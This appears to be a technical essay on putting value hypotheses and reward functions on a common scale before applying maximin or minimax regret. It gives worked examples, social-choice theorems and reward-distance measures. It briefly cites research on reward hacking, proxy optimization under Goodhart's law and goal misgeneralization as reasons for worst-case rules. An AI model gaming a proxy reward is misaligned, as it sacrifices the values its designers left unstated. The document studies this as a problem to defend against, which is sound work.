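# Putting utility functions on a common scale before applying maximin or minimax regret

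## Worst-case rules over uncertain values, and the example used throughout

Maximin and minimax regret are rules for choosing an action by how badly it could turn out. Textbook cases concern uncertainty about facts, such as whether a dam will hold, but an agent can apply the same rules when it is unsure about values. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a government whose members know everything a carbon tax would do but not how to weigh the interests of future people against those of people alive now. Similarly, a robot may know its surroundings perfectly but not which of several reward functions (formulas that score its behaviour) its designer had in mind. In both cases there are several candidate ways to score the options, and any of them may be the right one. Maximin selects the option whose lowest score across the candidates is highest, and minimax regret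 selects the option whose largest shortfall from the best score available under any one candidate is smallest.

To apply such a rule, the agent has to compare scores from different candidates, but the candidates themselves don't determine how. Different numbers can express the same preferences, yet changing the numbers in a scoring function can change which option the rule selects. Normalization means choosing one set of numbers for each candidate so that the comparison is meaningful, or at least defensible.

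### What the numbers in a utility function mean

A utility function assigns a real number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In standard decision theory, these numbers also determine the agent's preferences over lotteries, which are gambles that yield outcomes with known probabilities. The agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

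In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which some utility function represents an agent's preferences in this way. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, and its preferences must be transitive. If it ranks one lottery between two others, it must be indifferent between the middle one and some mixture of the other two. Mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must not change which of the two it prefers.

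The resulting function is "unique up to positive affine transformation" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, 2022). Such a transformation replaces u with a·u + b, where a > 0, and the new function represents the same preferences over outcomes and lotteries. The encyclopedia compares this to converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, where multiplying the reading by 9/5 and adding 32 gives the same temperature on a different scale.

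So a utility scale has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. Changing b moves the zero, which is the point that gets the value 0, and changing a stretches or shrinks the unit, which is the size of difference that counts as 1. Neither change affects ratios of differences. For example, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 20 to 25, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 9 degrees. But the claim that 20 degrees Celsius is "twice as warm" as 10 does not hold in Fahrenheit, where the two temperatures are 68 and 50.

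Moral theories can have the same structure. MacAskill and his co-authors use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons in favour of an option according to a theory, and many theories fix it only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant. Two kinds of comparison between theories do not follow from each theory's own preferences. A unit comparison is about whether the gap between two options on one theory is larger than the gap between two options on another. A level comparison is about whether option A is better on one theory than option B is on another.

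### Why an agent may hold several value hypotheses

A value hypothesis is a candidate utility, reward or choiceworthiness function. MacAskill and colleagues give fairly ordinary reasons for keeping more than one moral theory as a hypothesis: ethics is difficult, people who have thought about it equally hard disagree, and people are generally overconfident. People who report being 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time, and we have little reason to expect them to do better in ethics, where nobody can check the answers.

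Designers of AI systems have the more mundane problem of writing down their own preferences. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, observe that people find it very hard to state the strength of a preference as a precise number, and can easily confuse how good a state is in itself with how good it is as a route to other states. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call a related problem "specification uncertainty". They assume that a designer could write down the right reward function given enough time. Before doing that work, the designer doesn't know which piece of code would express it, and so has several candidates.

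Observing people instead of asking them still leaves a spread of possible values. Several reward functions can fit the same expert demonstrations, and Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that this ambiguity persists even with infinite data. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves a stronger result: for any observed behaviour and any reward function, some planning procedure turns that reward into that behaviour. One such procedure ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function without assumptions about how people plan.

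*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a less abstract example. An engineer, Alice, writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target over dirt and grass. She never thinks of lava, so she never chooses a penalty for it. Any penalty for lava, including none, would have produced the same good behaviour in the places where she tested the robot. So when the robot encounters lava, it should take seriously both the possibility that lava is harmless and the possibility that it is terrible.

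### Why guard against the worst hypothesis

The obvious alternative, optimizing the most plausible hypothesis, is risky because hard optimization can sacrifice anything the chosen utility function leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which a person cares about several attributes, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the machine's objective (the proxy) includes only some of them. If the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could lower it further to free resources for what the proxy rewards.

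That need not be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable. Their second theorem gives conditions under which it is a disaster. Suppose that, for every level of true utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually drives true utility down to any given level, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. In their illustration, a recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and its designers reward the first two. True utility rises for a while, flattens and then drops, ending in a loss. It also ends in a loss for every other pair of attributes the designers could have rewarded.

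This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as extreme errors in the proxy become more common relative to extreme values of the true goal, further optimization goes from useful to useless to harmful.

A worst-case rule offers some protection, since an action that wrecks something the proxy omits will score badly under any hypothesis that values it. Hadfield-Menell and co-authors tested this in a grid world. Their robot inferred which reward functions Alice might have meant, sampled from them, and planned its path against the least favourable one in the sample. It largely avoided the lava, which a robot that took the written reward literally would cross. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained policies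 against the worst reward function that keeps a given correlation with the proxy. In five test environments, these policies had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that only penalizes departures from a trusted policy.

The drawback of this protection is that a robot that shuns everything unfamiliar will, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede, avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava. The choice of hypotheses in the set also matters a great deal. If literally any reward function might be the right one, then for every policy there is some reward function under which it is half as bad as the worst policy available, a result that *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* takes from earlier work on corrupted rewards. Worst-case reasoning is therefore useful only when something, such as the correlation requirement, limits the set.

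### The two rules, and expected value

Write u_i(x) for the value of option x under hypothesis i. Maximin selects the option x that maximizes

min over i of u_i(x).

Regret is the amount by which an option falls short of the best that the agent could have done under the same hypothesis:

R_i(x) = (max over feasible y of u_i(y)) − u_i(x).

Minimax regret selects the option x that minimizes

max over i of R_i(x).

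Regan and Boutilier credit this second rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it, and they describe it as a game. The agent picks a policy, and an adversary then picks the feasible reward function under which that policy falls furthest short of the best alternative. If the chosen policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any reward function in the set. Regan and Boutilier prefer the rule to maximin because maximin is too conservative. A hypothesis under which every option scores terribly can determine the maximin choice even if the options barely differ under that hypothesis, while regret counts against an option only where a better one was available. Minimax regret has also been studied as a training objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that, under a certain kind of shift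 between training and deployment, near-optimal training for expected value can leave a system pursuing the wrong goal, a failure that near-optimal training for minimax expected regret rules out. This is encouraging for the rule, but the result doesn't address choosing between value hypotheses.

The main alternative to both rules is maximizing expected value, which most of the philosophical literature on moral uncertainty favours where it can be applied. The agent assigns a credence p_i to each hypothesis and maximizes the sum of p_i·u_i(x). One reason to use maximin instead is having no idea what the credences should be. Maximizing expected reward over a range of reward functions is also the same as maximizing their credence-weighted mean, so a robot that does this behaves as if it had only one reward function.

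Expected value, however, has the large advantage that it does not depend on where each hypothesis sets its zero. Adding a constant b to hypothesis j raises every option's total by the same amount, p_j·b, so the order of the options stays the same. The unit still matters, because multiplying hypothesis j by a constant changes how much weight every difference under j carries. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord note in a footnote to *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that, strictly, only differences in choiceworthiness need comparing between theories. For them, the hard questions are ones such as whether halving average wellbeing to quadruple the population is more wrong on average utilitarianism than failing to do so is on total utilitarianism. *Moral Uncertainty* accordingly sets level comparisons aside, and most work in this tradition fixes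 units and leaves zeros free.

A maximin agent cannot use that work unchanged. To find an option's worst score, it has to know whether a 6 under one hypothesis is higher or lower than a 5 under another. This is a level comparison, and it requires a common zero as well as a common unit. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors ran into this problem with their robot. Suppose the robot is choosing between two actions, and we shift the scores so that the second action gets exactly 0 under every hypothesis. Maximin then selects the second action unless the first is better under all of them. If we set the first action to 0 instead, maximin favors the first in the same way. The researchers regard this as plainly undesirable, because the zero of a reward function usually depends on how someone happened to write it.

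### Five options and two hypotheses

A small example shows the effect and can also illustrate the other points about scales. An agent has five options, A to E, and two value hypotheses, U and V.

| Option | U | V | Worst score | Regret under U | Regret under V | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
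| D | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| E | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Each step down the table lowers U and raises V. All five options are therefore Pareto-optimal, meaning that none beats another under one hypothesis while matching or beating it under the other. Since no option can be eliminated on this basis, the choice depends entirely on how the agent trades U against V.

With these numbers, maximin picks B, whose worst score is 6, and minimax regret also picks B, whose worst regret is 4. An agent with 60% credence in U would also pick B by expected value, which is 6.6 for B, 6.2 for C and 6 for A.

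Adding 10 to every V score gives 10, 16, 18, 19 and 20. This is a positive affine transformation with a = 1 and b = 10, so V still represents the same preferences. No option now scores lower on V than on U, so each option's worst score is its U score, and maximin picks A, the worst of the five options according to V. Subtracting 10 instead would make maximin pick E. The expected values all rise by 4, so B still has the highest. Minimax regret also still picks B, because V's best score rises by the same 10 as the others, although a change of unit can change its choice.

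It is easy to fix a scale without much discussion. Liu and colleagues restrict their set to reward functions that share the same mean and standard deviation under a reference policy, and they remark that the particular values don't affect which policy is best. That is correct as long as the same two values apply to the whole set. If each reward function has its own mean, the best policy can change, just as adding 10 to V alone changed the choice from B to A.

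An agent that wants to apply a worst-case rule to hypotheses like these should first work out which rescalings can change its choice, because it can ignore the rest. It should then remove any differences between the functions that don't reflect disagreement about values, so that it doesn't calibrate the scale to mere differences in notation. Next, it can look for a real common scale, some shared fact that links the hypotheses. If it finds none, it needs to set a zero and a unit by convention and decide which options to measure them over. If it rejects comparison altogether, it can use rankings instead. Finally, it should vary the choices it made along the way and check whether the selected action changes.

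## Finding which rescalings change the choice

The agent can ignore changes to the utility numbers that don't affect a rule's choice. These changes differ between maximin and minimax regret, so the two rules require different comparisons between hypotheses.

### What each rule can ignore

Maximin uses only the order of the scores. Let φ be any strictly increasing function, meaning one that always turns a larger number into a larger number. If the agent replaces every score u_i(x) with φ(u_i(x)), using the same φ for all hypotheses, the worst score of x becomes φ of the old worst score, and the options keep their order. Squaring all the scores in the five-option example, for instance, leaves maximin with B, whose worst score is now 36 instead of 6. Level comparisons are therefore enough for maximin. (This holds for a fixed list of options. An agent that can also choose by lottery has to average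 scores, and a nonlinear φ can change the order of averages.)

Unit comparisons are enough for minimax regret, because it depends on the sizes of differences and never compares a score under one hypothesis with a score under another. Suppose the agent replaces each u_i with a·u_i + b_i, where the multiplier a > 0 is the same for every hypothesis and the shift b_i can differ. The shifts cancel, as in the earlier example, so every regret R_i(x) is multiplied by a and the choice stays the same.

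A rescaling can change one rule's choice without changing the other's. Adding 10 to V changed maximin's choice from B to A but left minimax regret's choice at B. Squaring all the scores in that shifted version leaves maximin's choice at A but changes minimax regret's from B to C, because B's worst regret becomes 144 and C's only 76.

Multiplying the utility functions by different numbers can change the choice under either rule. If we halve V in the original table, maximin picks C, with a worst score of 4 against B's 3. If we double V instead, minimax regret picks C, with a worst regret of 5 against B's 8.

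Someone who doubles V may be writing the same hypothesis in smaller units or describing a different hypothesis, on which everything matters twice as much. The algebra is the same in both cases. The philosopher Nebel has developed a framework for well-being that replaces the numbers with the properties they stand for, partly to distinguish real changes from changes of unit.

### Minimax regret is maximin with a particular zero

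Write M_i for the best feasible value under hypothesis i, and shift each hypothesis so that this value becomes 0:

v_i(x) = u_i(x) − M_i = −R_i(x).

The smallest v_i(x) is then minus the largest regret of x, so maximizing the smallest v_i(x) is the same as minimizing the largest regret. Minimax regret is therefore maximin applied after shifting each hypothesis's utilities so that their maximum is 0. Adding a different constant to each hypothesis's utilities doesn't affect minimax regret, because shifting the maximum to 0 cancels the constant.

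This is also why both rules picked B in the original table. U and V both peak at 10, so the shift is the same for both, and a common shift doesn't change which option maximin picks.

Puppe and Schlag use this device in a proof in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (2006). They study uncertainty about facts, so their states of the world correspond to the value hypotheses here. Their work builds on Milnor's axiomatic study of decision rules in *Games Against Nature* (1951). To derive minimax regret from axioms, they first adjust the payoffs so that the best payoff is the same in every state, a trick they credit to Herman Chernoff, and then follow Milnor's argument. Equalizing the worst payoffs instead leads to maximin joy, a less familiar rule that maximizes the smallest gain over the worst available option.

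Puppe and Schlag show that even a rule built from differences within each state needs a comparison between states. Suppose the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1 in one state and 10, 20 and 25 in another. Maximin then depends only on the payoff in the first state. But a rule that depends only on the payoff in the second state satisfies all of Milnor's axioms for maximin equally well. The only axiom that connects the states requires that relabelling them make no difference, and it imposes no constraint when no payoff can occur in both. The axioms for minimax regret have the same gap. Each set of axioms singles out its rule only if the ranges of possible payoffs overlap by more than a single point. If the five options yield the only possible scores, adding 10 to V breaks this condition, because U runs from 0 to 10 and V then runs from 10 to 20.

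### Separate shifts can make maximin choose any Pareto-optimal option

Maximin's choice depends on where we set the zero of each utility function. If nothing constrains these zeros, we can set them to make maximin select any Pareto-optimal option.

Suppose x is a Pareto-optimal option, and we add the constant b_i = −u_i(x) to each hypothesis's utility function u_i. Now x scores 0 under every hypothesis, so its worst score is 0. Because x is Pareto-optimal, no rival y can score at least 0 under every hypothesis and more than 0 under at least one. So y either scores below 0 under some hypothesis, which makes its worst score lower than x's, or ties with x under every hypothesis. Maximin therefore picks x or an option that ties with x under every hypothesis.

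With two hypotheses, only the difference between the two shifts affects the choice, so we can keep U fixed and shift V. The table lists each option's worst score.

| Added to V | A | B | C | D | E | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | B |
| −5 | −5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | C |
| −8 | −8 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | D |
| −10 | −10 | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 | E |

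The choice changes at shifts of 7, −1, −7 and −9. Lowering V makes it the lowest-scoring hypothesis more often, so the choice moves towards the options V favours.

### Separate multipliers can do the same to minimax regret

Shifting the utility functions doesn't affect minimax regret, but freely chosen multipliers cause the same problem as before. Again let x be a Pareto-optimal option, this time from a finite set. If x has no regret under any hypothesis, it is best under all of them and wins whatever the multipliers are. Otherwise, we can choose the multipliers as follows.

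- Where R_i(x) is positive, multiply hypothesis i by 1/R_i(x). The regret of x under that hypothesis becomes 1.
- Where R_i(x) is 0, multiply hypothesis i by a number so large that every option with any regret under it ends up with a regret above 1. Such a number exists because a finite set of options has a smallest positive regret.

The worst regret of x is now 1. Any rival that doesn't tie with x everywhere must be worse than x under some hypothesis j. If x had positive regret under j, its rescaled regret there is exactly 1, so the rival's is above 1. If x had no regret under j, the rival has some, and the large multiplier raises it above 1. In both cases the rival's worst regret is larger than x's, so minimax regret picks x.

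In the example we can again leave U alone and change only V. The entries are now worst regrets, so the smallest wins.

| V multiplied by | A | B | C | D | E | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 10 | A |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 | B |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 10 | C |
| 8 | 80 | 32 | 16 | 9 | 10 | D |
| 20 | 200 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 | E |

The choice changes at multipliers of 0.3, 1.25, 4.5 and 10. An agent that knew only that a unit of V is worth between half a unit and one unit of U would still pick B, so partial comparability can sometimes be enough to settle the choice. Weighted Chebyshev scalarization, a method in multi-objective optimization, uses the same mathematics but varies the multipliers deliberately to trace out the Pareto-optimal options.

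Multipliers can also change which option has the highest expected value, but no positive weights on U and V give D the highest weighted sum. A lottery with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of E scores 1 under U, the same as D, and 9.6 under V, where D scores 9. So for any positive weights, C or E has a higher weighted sum than D. Under maximin or minimax regret, D can also be the choice if the scales are unconstrained.

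### Sen's classes of comparability

Social choice theorists have studied this problem for decades, with people in place of hypotheses. A planner has a welfare function for each person and wants to rank the options for society as a whole. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen classified the possibilities by which changes to the welfare functions preserve the information in them. The planner's ranking should be the same for any two sets of functions that carry the same information. The results can be applied to value hypotheses because the framework doesn't require the functions to measure welfare. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, observe that the framework can be read as multi-objective decision theory.

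The table uses the class definitions from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, except for the last row, which comes from d'Aspremont and Gevers. Here φ is a strictly increasing function, and every multiplier is positive. A subscript i means that the change can differ between hypotheses.

| Class | Changes that lose no information | Comparable across hypotheses | Examples of rules that fit |
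|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, non-comparable | φ_i(u_i) | Nothing | Rules based on rankings |
| Cardinal, non-comparable | a_i·u_i + b_i | Nothing | Rules that normalize first |
| Ordinal, level-comparable | φ(u_i) | Levels | Maximin |
| Cardinal, unit-comparable | a·u_i + b_i | Units | Minimax regret, expected value |
| Cardinal, fully comparable | a·u_i + b | Levels and units | All three of these |
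| Ratio scale, separate units | a_i·u_i | The zero | Relative regret |

There is no separate class for hypotheses that share a movable zero but each have their own unit, because with separate units a common zero helps only if it is fixed. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, prove that a movable common zero is no better than no comparability at all for a rule that has to handle every possible set of scores. This is because common shifts and separate multipliers combine into separate shifts. For example, adding 10 to both U and V, halving V, subtracting 10 from both, and then doubling V leaves U unchanged but lowers V by 10, which is enough to make maximin pick E.

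The same 1977 paper examines what level comparisons commit a planner to. Its main subject is leximin, which is maximin with a tie-breaker. If two options have equal worst scores, leximin compares their second-worst scores, and so on. Suppose we add a third hypothesis that gives all five options −100. Maximin then ranks them equally because they all have the same worst score, while leximin compares their second-worst scores and picks B.

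One characterization of leximin, which d'Aspremont and Gevers credit to an argument by Peter Hammond, uses a strong condition. If two people disagree about x and y, everyone else is indifferent, and one of the two is worse off than the other under both options, the worse-off person decides. Leximin is the only rule that satisfies this condition and also ranks two options by their own scores alone, treats all people alike, and prefers x to y whenever x is better for someone and worse for nobody.

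A second characterization replaces the assumption that the worse-off person wins with two others, that only levels are comparable and that people who are indifferent between all the options have no influence. Together with the same three conditions, these assumptions force the planner to side with the worse-off person in every such conflict or with the better-off person in every one. Ruling out leximax, which mirrors leximin by giving priority to the best-off, leaves only leximin.

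These theorems apply less well to value hypotheses than to people. A badly off person has a claim on others' concern, but low scores don't make a hypothesis badly off, and they may be low only because of where someone put the zero. Treating all people alike is also more natural than treating all hypotheses alike, since the agent may find some hypotheses more plausible than others.

### Why rescaling every hypothesis separately leads to an impossibility

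Suppose that no comparison between hypotheses is meaningful, so that each hypothesis may have its own shift and multiplier. A theorem by Kenneth Arrow, which Sen extended to this case, then rules out every method that meets five modest-looking conditions, provided there are at least three options:

- The method works for every possible set of scores.
- It produces a complete and transitive ranking.
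- If every hypothesis ranks x above y, so does the method.
- The ranking of x and y depends only on the scores of x and y (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No hypothesis is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail whatever the other hypotheses imply.

Arrow's original version assumed that only the order of a person's preferences means anything. Utilities that also represent preferences over lotteries contain information about relative strength of preference, but independence prevents the method from using it. When the method compares x and y, it can use only their two scores under each hypothesis, and by choosing a shift and a multiplier we can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order. If U scores A at 10 and B at 7, we can rewrite these as 1 and 0, or as 1,000 and −1,000, so only their order is meaningful. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out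 that comparing the sizes of differences takes at least three measurements.

Normalization avoids the theorem by giving up independence. Range normalization, for example, maps the worst option under each hypothesis to 0 and the best to 1. The result doesn't depend on the shift and multiplier in a hypothesis's original scores, but the normalized scores of x and y now depend on the scores of the best and worst options. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) normalize this way, add up the results, and treat the loss of independence as unavoidable. If a person's own preferences are the only evidence of how strongly they prefer x to y, that evidence has to come from comparing x and y with other options.

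This drawback appears in the example if V scores option E at 40 instead of 10 and all other scores stay the same. Range normalization would then divide V's scores by 40, giving B a worst score of 0.15 and C a worst score of 0.2. C would rank above B, even though only E's score changed. Maximin on the unnormalized scores would still rank B first.

Whether this is a defect depends on how one interprets the third option's score. A score of 40 for E might show that the gap between B and C is minor by V's standards, in which case it is reasonable to take the score into account. It might also reflect an extravagant claim about E that has no bearing on B and C. The theorem is compatible with both readings, but it implies that an agent with no real comparison between hypotheses can't satisfy all five conditions. Because of the same dependence on other options, adding an option can change the choice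 between the old ones.

Minimax regret violates independence even when the agent can compare units, because an option's regret depends on the best feasible option. For example, raising V's score for E to 40 raises B's worst regret to 34 and C's to 32, so C overtakes B here too. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that, if units are comparable and levels are not, adding up the scores is the only method that satisfies independence, treats everyone alike and prefers x to y whenever x is better for someone and worse for nobody. Minimax regret doesn't add up scores, so it can't satisfy all three conditions, even with a tie-breaker.

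Puppe and Schlag find a similar difference when new options become available. Adding an option never changes how maximin ranks the existing ones, but it can change how minimax regret ranks them if the new option is better than every existing one in some state.

### Relative regret depends on the zero

Another way to deal with separate multipliers is to express each shortfall as a fraction of the best available value:

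(M_i − u_i(x)) / M_i.

Multiplying hypothesis i's utilities by a positive constant multiplies the numerator and denominator by that constant, so this fraction, the relative regret, stays the same. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* recommends the Pareto-optimal option whose largest relative regret is smallest or, equivalently, whose smallest ratio u_i(x)/M_i is largest.

A lower bound on that ratio that holds under every hypothesis also holds for any weighted sum of the hypotheses' utility functions, because the best value of a sum can't exceed the sum of the separate best values. For example, if x achieves at least 60% of the best value under each hypothesis, it also achieves at least 60% of the best value of any weighted sum. An agent therefore gets the same protection whether it believes that exactly one of its hypotheses is right or that the truth is some unknown mixture of them.

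The paper illustrates the rule with five options scored on three criteria: (24, 20, 16), (7, 6, 32), (1, 2, 60), (22, 22, 16) and (12, 6, 36). Ordinary minimax regret selects the third option, maximin ties the first and fourth, and relative regret selects the fifth. Multiplying the three criteria by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 gives the third option the largest worst regret instead of the smallest, and maximin then selects the fifth. Relative regret still selects the fifth, as it would for any positive multipliers.

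Shifts are different, because adding a constant to a hypothesis changes M_i but not the shortfall. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* requires non-negative scores and presents this as no real restriction, because one can always add a constant. Adding a constant doesn't affect which option is best for any given set of weights, but it changes the ratios. In the paper's example, adding 1 to every score on the third criterion changes the choice. The smallest ratio for the first and fourth options rises from 16/60 to 17/61 (about 0.279), which puts them ahead of the fifth option, whose smallest ratio remains 6/22 (about 0.273).

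Relative regret therefore suits hypotheses that have a meaningful zero but no common unit. The table of classes lists this as the ratio scale with separate units, and d'Aspremont and Gevers stress that the zero is still comparable on such a scale. If the zeros are arbitrary, relative regret is as easy to manipulate as the other rules. Minimizing the largest relative regret is the same as multiplying each hypothesis by 1/M_i and then minimizing the largest ordinary regret. By choosing the shifts, we can give the M_i any positive values, and so produce whatever multipliers the earlier proof requires. Any Pareto-optimal option in a finite set can therefore win. In the five-option example, relative regret picks B, and adding 30 to V makes it pick A.

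## Removing differences between reward functions that carry no disagreement about values

When the options are ways for a robot or a program to behave over time, the value hypotheses are usually reward functions. Two reward functions can differ greatly and still rank every way of behaving in the same order. Some of the differences between them have no effect on a worst-case rule, but others change the zero or the unit of the utility scale and so can change which option the rule chooses.

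### Rewards, returns and policies

A sequential decision problem, or Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. A reward function r assigns a number r(s, a, s') to every such transition. The return of a whole history is the discounted sum of its rewards,

first reward + γ × second reward + γ² × third reward + …,

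where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The policies are the agent's options here, and J_i(π), the expected return of π under reward function r_i, is the score u_i(x) that maximin and minimax regret work with.

A reward function assigns a number to every transition, but preferences between policies depend only on expected returns. So there are many more ways to rewrite a reward function than a plain list of utilities without changing the preferences they represent.

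### Potential shaping moves the zero

Designers often add bonuses for progress so that a program learns faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and add to every reward

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Over a history that passes through s0, s1, s2 and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

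[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + …

The intermediate potentials cancel, so after T steps only γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s0) remains. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term goes to 0 as T grows, and every history that starts in s0 loses exactly Φ(s0), whatever the agent does. If the problem ends after finitely many steps, Φ has to be 0 in the final states, or the loss would depend on where the agent finished. With a random starting state, every policy loses the expected value of Φ(s0).

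Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case that raises every return by c/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step raises all returns by 100.

As a converse, Ng and colleagues proved that any change to a reward function other than shaping and positive rescaling can make a worse policy look best, unless we assume more about the environment.

Shaping adds the same constant to every policy's score, which can change which policy maximin selects, but not which policy minimax regret selects. Suppose a robot travels from a depot to a goal in two steps, by a northern or a southern route, with γ = 0.5 and two candidate reward functions, r_1 and r_2. We shape r_2 with a potential of 7 at the depot, 10 at the northern halfway point, 4 at the southern one and 0 at the goal.

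| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Return under r_1 | 6 | 3 |
| Rewards under r_2, step by step | 2, then 12 | 5, then 8 |
| Return under r_2 | 8 | 9 |
| Rewards under shaped r_2 | 0, then 2 | 0, then 4 |
| Return under shaped r_2 | 1 | 2 |

With the original r_2, the worst scores are 6 for north and 3 for south, so maximin picks north. With the shaped version, the worst scores are 1 and 2, so maximin picks south. Randomizing between the routes would not raise the worst score in either case. The largest regrets are 1 for north and 3 for south in both cases. If the set of hypotheses contains several shaped copies of one reward function, only the copy with the largest starting potential can affect maximin's choice, because it has the lowest returns.

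Reward functions inferred from behaviour inherently have this problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this to econometrics, where Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that choices reveal a person's per-period utilities only up to a potential of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces and notes that behaviour also leaves undetermined the rewards on transitions the expert never makes. An agent can safely treat the choice of potential as notation, but the undetermined rewards are a real question about values, like the missing penalty for lava, because a different policy may make those transitions.

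### Redistributing reward over successor states

Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. One reward function gives 5 in either state, and another gives 10 in one and 0 in the other. The action's expected reward is 5 under both, so if the functions are otherwise identical, every policy has the same expected return under both. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) says that two reward functions differ by S'-redistribution when, for each state and action, they have the same expected reward over the next state.

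Redistribution leaves every expected return unchanged, so it affects neither maximin nor minimax regret. But this depends on the transition probabilities. If the rewarded state occurred 90% of the time, the action would be worth 9 under the second function and still 5 under the first. An agent that might later face different probabilities shouldn't treat the two functions as the same hypothesis.

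In a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive rescaling turns one into the other. Skalse and colleagues take this theorem from earlier work by Skalse and Abate. Redistribution leaves returns unchanged, shaping adds a constant to them and rescaling multiplies them by a positive constant, so the returns under two such functions are related by J' = a·J + b, with a > 0. Putting the functions on a common scale therefore requires only choosing a zero and a unit.

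*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) fully characterizes a larger class of changes to a reward function, those that preserve only the optimal policies. An agent using a worst-case rule has to keep the differences between reward functions that such changes create. For example, lowering the second-best policy's return from 9 to 2 leaves the best policy optimal but greatly increases the regret of choosing the second-best.

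### EPIC, DARD and STARC

Researchers have removed these differences mostly to measure how far a learned reward function is from the intended one. Their methods map each reward function to a canonical form, divide the result by some measure of its size, and compute a distance between the two rescaled functions.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first such method, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Its canonical form is

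C(r)(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + E[γ·r(s', A, S') − r(s, A, S') − γ·r(S, A, S')],

where S and S' are states drawn independently from a fixed distribution and A is a randomly drawn action. Raising Φ(s) lowers r(s, a, s') but raises −E[r(s, A, S')] by the same amount, and the two terms containing s' cancel similarly. The last term removes any leftover constant. All shaped versions of a reward function therefore have the same canonical form. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation ignores scale, so this amounts to dividing each canonical reward by its L2 norm (the square root of a weighted sum of squares) and taking half the L2 distance between the results.

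By design, EPIC uses no information about how the environment works. In an early gridworld test, two reward functions had the same optimal policy if the agent's moves were reliable but different ones if it could slip towards a cliff. Their EPIC distance was 0.27, whereas comparing policies trained in the reliable version could have made them appear equivalent.

The drawback is that EPIC's averages include impossible transitions, such as jumps between distant states, where a learned reward function may be badly wrong. DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), from Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, draws the random states from the transition probabilities instead:

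C(r)(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + E[γ·r(s', A, S'') − r(s, A, S') − γ·r(S', A, S'')],

where S' follows s and S'' follows s'. The distance is again based on correlation. Skalse and colleagues object that the last term pairs successors of s with successors of s', which no shaping bonus can do. The canonical form may therefore not be a shaped version of the original, and nobody has shown that it ranks policies the same way. The pairing can also bring impossible transitions back in. An agent might use DARD to compare two reward functions, but it shouldn't plan with the canonical rewards.

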